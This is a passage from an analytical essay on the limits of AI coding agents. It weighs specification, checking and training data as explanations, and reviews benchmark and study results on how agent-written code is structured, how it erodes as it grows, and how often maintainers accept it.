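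Pretraining would leave the same gap, because published papers describe the approach that worked and seldom explain which approaches the researchers abandoned or how they knew when to give up. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, agents were good at skills that both published text and automatic rewards cover, such as summarizing literature and running experiments, and bad at skills that neither covers. Karpathy made a similar point about finished code, which contains no record of how it was developed.

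Paper Instruments has also tried to supply the missing practice by training an open model on tasks with no automatic check, such as legal chronologies and investment memos, using a reward designed separately for each task. Scores rose by an average of 4.1 points across six benchmarks of office work. The company sells the model and the benchmarks aren't about software, but the result suggests that developers can train models on work that tests can't grade. People who stress specification can fairly reply that someone had to work out what a good memo contains before designing a reward for it, and that nobody has done this for a kind of product that doesn't exist yet.

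### Telling the two explanations apart

The Bun port had both an exact check and ample coverage, while the research papers had neither, so both explanations predict success on the port and failure on the papers. Cases with an exact check or ample coverage, but not both, are more useful for telling the explanations apart.

| | Public code and training cover it well | Public code and training cover it poorly |
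|---|---|---|
| Exact check while working | Port of Bun: done in 11 days | Short programs in Whitespace; the 2026 proofs: done by the strongest models |
| Noisy check or none | Karpathy's video dashboard: done in 30 minutes | New training method; research papers: failed |

Agents appear to fail only when both are missing, so either one may be enough. The evidence for the top right of the table is fairly strong. The bottom left rests on one anecdote about a small program, and the low scores on Real-SWE's ordinary but loosely specified business tasks count against it. But Real-SWE's code was private, so public code may have covered it less well than it seems.

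An experiment could fill the gap. Researchers would collect, say, 40 requests for programs that nobody has published, half of them for ordinary software and half for unusual software. For each request, the future users would decide what they want, and experts would turn those decisions into tests. One group of agents would get only the original request, a second would also get the users' decisions in writing, and a third would get the tests as well. Skilled programmers would work from the same three sets of material for comparison, because an agent's failure to guess the users' unstated decisions would prove nothing when no person could guess them either.

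If written decisions alone brought the agents close to the human programmers, the problem would be specification. If the agents also needed the tests, the problem would be checking. If they still did worse with both, and the gap was larger on the unusual half, that would be the best evidence yet for the training-data view. For the remaining comparison, a developer could give one copy of a model extra practice on open-ended requests, graded by people, and test it again with only the bare request. Any improvement would have to come from the training, since the agent would have no new information about what the users wanted.

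## Does the code hold together as it grows?

The Rust version of Bun passed its whole test suite, but tests check only what a program does. Whether the next feature will take a day or a month depends on how the code is arranged, which those tests don't measure. People who think training data limits coding agents expect them to be weakest at arranging code, and to do worse as a project grows.

### One file where people wrote several

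In ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program that they can run but not read, and they decide how to organize the code. Yang, Lieret and colleagues compared the original source with only those 207 attempts that passed at least 75% of the hidden tests, so that both programs in each comparison did roughly the same job. The typical original had 3,068 lines in 15 files, and the typical agent version had 1,173 lines in 3 files. Agents used a shallower folder structure than the original in 67% of cases and a deeper one in 2%.

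They also wrote far fewer functions, and longer ones. The originals differ between table rows because each model reached 75% on different programs.

| Model | Functions in the original (median) | Functions in the agent's version (median) | Lines per function, original | Lines per function, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 133 | 39 | 25 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 182 | 44 | 24 | 35 |
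| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 | 26 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88 | 9 | 24 | 26 |

Some of this difference is harmless. An agent's version could fail a quarter of the tests, so it may lack some features. Agents chose Python in 36% of all runs, and Python usually needs fewer lines than the C, Go or Rust used in the originals. Nobody told the agents that anyone would extend the program, and a person writing a one-off copy might also use a single file.

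Writing all the code at once explains little of why models write fewer, longer functions than people do. GPT-5.4 produced nearly all its code in one edit, whereas Sonnet 4.6 went back to change files 18 times per program on average. Sonnet 4.6 still wrote only a quarter as many functions as the human programmers, and its functions were almost 50% longer.

These results don't fit the simplest version of the training-data view, in which models merely imitate their training text. That text includes many projects that people divided neatly into folders, so imitation alone would have produced something closer to 15 files.

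### Extending the same program again and again

A program in three files causes no problems until someone has to change it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, published in March 2026 and extended in May) measures what happens when agents have to change their own code. It has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints, and at each one the agent must extend its earlier code to meet a new requirement. The agent starts each checkpoint in a fresh session, with the code but no record of the previous conversation, and never sees the tests.

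In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code over five checkpoints. The tool first supports Python files, then JavaScript and C++, then patterns based on the structure of the code, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python has to rework it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

"Slop" is slang for bulky, low-quality AI output, and Orlanski and colleagues track two forms of it. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which goes up by one with each "if" or loop. Each function *f* has a mass,

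mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines in f),

and the program's erosion is

erosion = (mass of the functions with CC above 10) / (mass of all functions).

Suppose a program has ten functions of 25 lines with a CC of 4, and one function of 100 lines with a CC of 20. Each small function has a mass of 4 × 5 = 20, so together they have 200. The large one has 20 × 10 = 200, so erosion is 50%. If the agent adds a feature by expanding the large function to 400 lines and a CC of 40, its mass becomes 800 and erosion rises to 80%. If the agent instead writes ten more small functions of the same size and CC, erosion falls to 33%.

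The other measure is

verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other lines) / (all lines).

In the May version, none of 15 models solved any problem from start to finish. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints, including the tests from earlier checkpoints. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7 over a problem. In one run, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, with an almost identical pair of branches for each of seven options.

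For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 public Python projects and up to 30 past commits from each. The agents' code was on average twice as eroded (0.68 against 0.34) and 2.3 times as verbose (0.44 against 0.19). Its erosion also rose five times as fast per step, but that ratio is hard to interpret because a checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a commit may change only a few lines. The verbosity measure is also biased against agents, unlike the erosion measure, because its rules came partly from wasteful code that people had seen agents write.

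Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard for the same 36 problems, had added newer models by late 2026. A model's effort setting controls how much it reasons before it acts.

| Model and effort | Checkpoints passing all tests, old and new | Checkpoints passing core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 9.2% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
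| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 72.5% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 473 human projects | | | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Newer models meet more of the core requirements and write less clutter. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra writes less verbose code than the average human project contains. But erosion has not fallen steadily, and the best strict score has risen by only three checkpoints since GPT-5.5. Over roughly the same months, the share of ProgramBench programs that models rebuilt perfectly rose from almost nothing to between 7% and 19%.

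The strict score is a poor measure of structure, though. GPT-6 Astra passed the core tests at 136 checkpoints, all the new tests at 62, and all the tests, old and new, at 32. The biggest loss comes from unusual inputs and error handling in the newest feature. Suppose an agent had a 32% chance of passing the new tests at every checkpoint, and any failure spoiled all the later ones. It would fully pass about

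0.32 + 0.32² + 0.32³ + … ≈ 0.47

checkpoints per problem, or 17 in all. GPT-6 Astra did better than that, presumably because some problems are easier than others. Early mistakes that the agent never repairs are therefore enough to produce the low scores, even if the code stays perfectly easy to extend.

Other evidence also suggests that untidy code is not what makes agents struggle. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) had agents make a change on top of either an agent's code or a person's. They more often did worse on agent code, with a gap of up to 13.1% in the share of tasks solved. The usual measures of maintainability, such as counts of branches and duplicate lines, generally didn't explain the difference.

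### Half a million lines in six weeks

ArtCraft, a suite of Rust apps that imitate commercial software such as Photoshop and Microsoft Office, is far larger than the small programs in SlopCodeBench. Rupture Brief Tech's *Coding Agents Wrote ArtCraft's First Code Before Outsiders Took Over* (2026) describes a December 2026 preprint in which Dominik Sobania and Martin Briesch analyzed the public history of the suite's first 13 apps. A small team had agents write almost all of the initial code, and hundreds of outside contributors then took over most of the work. Within six weeks, the first seven apps released averaged about half a million lines, including tests, and 300 authors each.

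Bug fixes made up 30% to 40% of all commits and pull requests (proposed changes) in ArtCraft. Sobania and Briesch compared this with 70 projects from before AI coding, the ten most bookmarked on GitHub from each year between 2014 and 2020. ArtCraft's share of fixes was up to twice what those projects started with. The older projects took about three years to reach 300 authors.

The comparison shows that ArtCraft attracted contributors extraordinarily fast and that fixes made up an unusually large share of its commits. It can't show that agents write buggier code, because that share also depends on how people divide their work into commits. If a team adds 100 features in 300 commits and then makes 60 fix commits, fixes are 17% of the total. If agents add the same features in 100 larger commits, followed by the same 60 fixes, the share is 37.5%. More people also find more bugs, and *The Customer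 Is the Builder* (2026) counted 2,075 outsiders who filed reports in the project's first 12 days.

Sobania and Briesch identified fixes by rules such as a title that begins with "fix:", so differences in labeling habits between 2014 and 2026 could also affect the figures. They did not separate agents' fixes from people's, so their suggestion that people handle the harder repairs is a guess. In other projects, *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that whoever opened a pull request to fix a bug usually wrote the fix too. Agents wrote an average of 79–92% of the commits in pull requests that agents opened, while an average of only 0.8% of the commits in pull requests that people opened carried signs of an agent. Agents can therefore complete a repair largely on their own, though these shares don't measure how hard the repairs were.

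ArtCraft's apps also copy existing products, so the team had a reference for what each one should do. Even so, their median rating in the project's own roadmaps in October was 50% ready for real work.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Maintainers, the people responsible for a project, judge both what a change does and whether they want to maintain the code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for that strictness, METR estimated that maintainers would still have rejected about half of the agents' test-passing changes.

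Some of the changes were rejected only for poor style, while others broke other parts of the project or didn't solve the reported problem. Newer models did better, and the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. METR warns against treating the result as a fixed limit, because the agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments. The average human fix was only about 17 lines long, so the study provides little evidence about large systems.

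More recent tests grade code against rules based on maintainers' standards. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses tasks by more than 20 open-source developers, who each spent over 40 hours per task. A solution gets partial credit for each rule it meets, such as reusing existing code or fixing every instance of a bug, but it scores zero if it breaks a rule that would block acceptance. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in the subject. The same two models ranked highest in November on Pigott's *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), scoring 67.3% and 63.7% on requests whose typical solution changes 471 lines.

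Real projects also accept agents' work less often than people's. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Davis, 2026) compared 1,130 agent changes meant to make software faster with 1,130 human ones. Projects accepted 54.4% of the agents' changes and 73.3% of the people's, although both groups used similar techniques.

### Why agents build this way

Poor instructions explain much of the untidiness. When Orlanski and colleagues gave agents a list of bad habits to avoid, erosion in GPT-5.5's code fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the average for human projects, and erosion in GPT-5.4's fell from 0.51 to 0.28. Models can evidently write tidier code but often don't unless asked. With most models, though, the code started tidier but still degraded at about the same rate. With the list, GPT-5.5 also passed all the tests at fewer checkpoints, 18 instead of 29.

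We would expect that price if training rewards passing tests and ignores structure. Under the usual reward, a tangled program that passes earns as much as a neat one. Opus 5.5's results at different effort settings also fit this explanation. It cost four times as much per checkpoint at extra-high effort as at medium, and its code was much less eroded but no more correct. METR's maintainers also rejected changes for faults that tests don't check. Still, none of these studies varied the training, so the evidence is indirect. Developers could reward good structure, but they would need graders for it. Such graders are scarce, perhaps because they take so long to build. Cognition's developers spent 40 hours per task.

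Limited working memory can't explain the results on small programs. At ten tokens a line, the typical ProgramBench solution takes up about 12,000 tokens, a small fraction of what a current model can read at once. Half a million lines would take about 5 million tokens, roughly 19 times the limit in the RepoFactory tests, so memory probably matters for projects like ArtCraft. Agents in SlopCodeBench also lose their reasons for the design between sessions. The programmers Naur described had the same trouble with a compiler they hadn't written. Letting agents keep notes from one checkpoint to the next would show how much this loss affects their work.

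The remaining explanation is that public code shows finished designs without the decisions behind them, which is the closest to the training-data view. It fits the finding that instructions lowered erosion but didn't slow its growth. Published code has many short functions, but it seldom records why a programmer expected one part to change and kept it separate. Agents that had to write a plan before coding also produced tidier programs, but they passed fewer checkpoints than agents without a plan. One weakness in this argument is that the human figures come from existing projects. A good programmer given the same 36 problems, with the same surprises, might also write code that degrades.

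Agents do poorly even at extending ordinary software, which suggests that unfamiliarity isn't the main cause. SlopCodeBench's problems include a backup scheduler, a password manager and a text-sharing service, all of which resemble plenty of public code. If training data were the limit, unusual projects should also degrade faster, but the evidence for that is only anecdotal. In *Astra for Coding*, Ronacher (2026) describes leaving GPT-6 Astra to build a version of Python with different rules for concurrency and variable scope, an unfamiliar combination of well-known ideas. The model organized the work itself, used about 4 billion tokens in 35 hours and, in Ronacher's judgment, delivered nothing of value. Without an equally long run on a conventional program, we can't tell whether the unusual design or the length of the job caused the failure.
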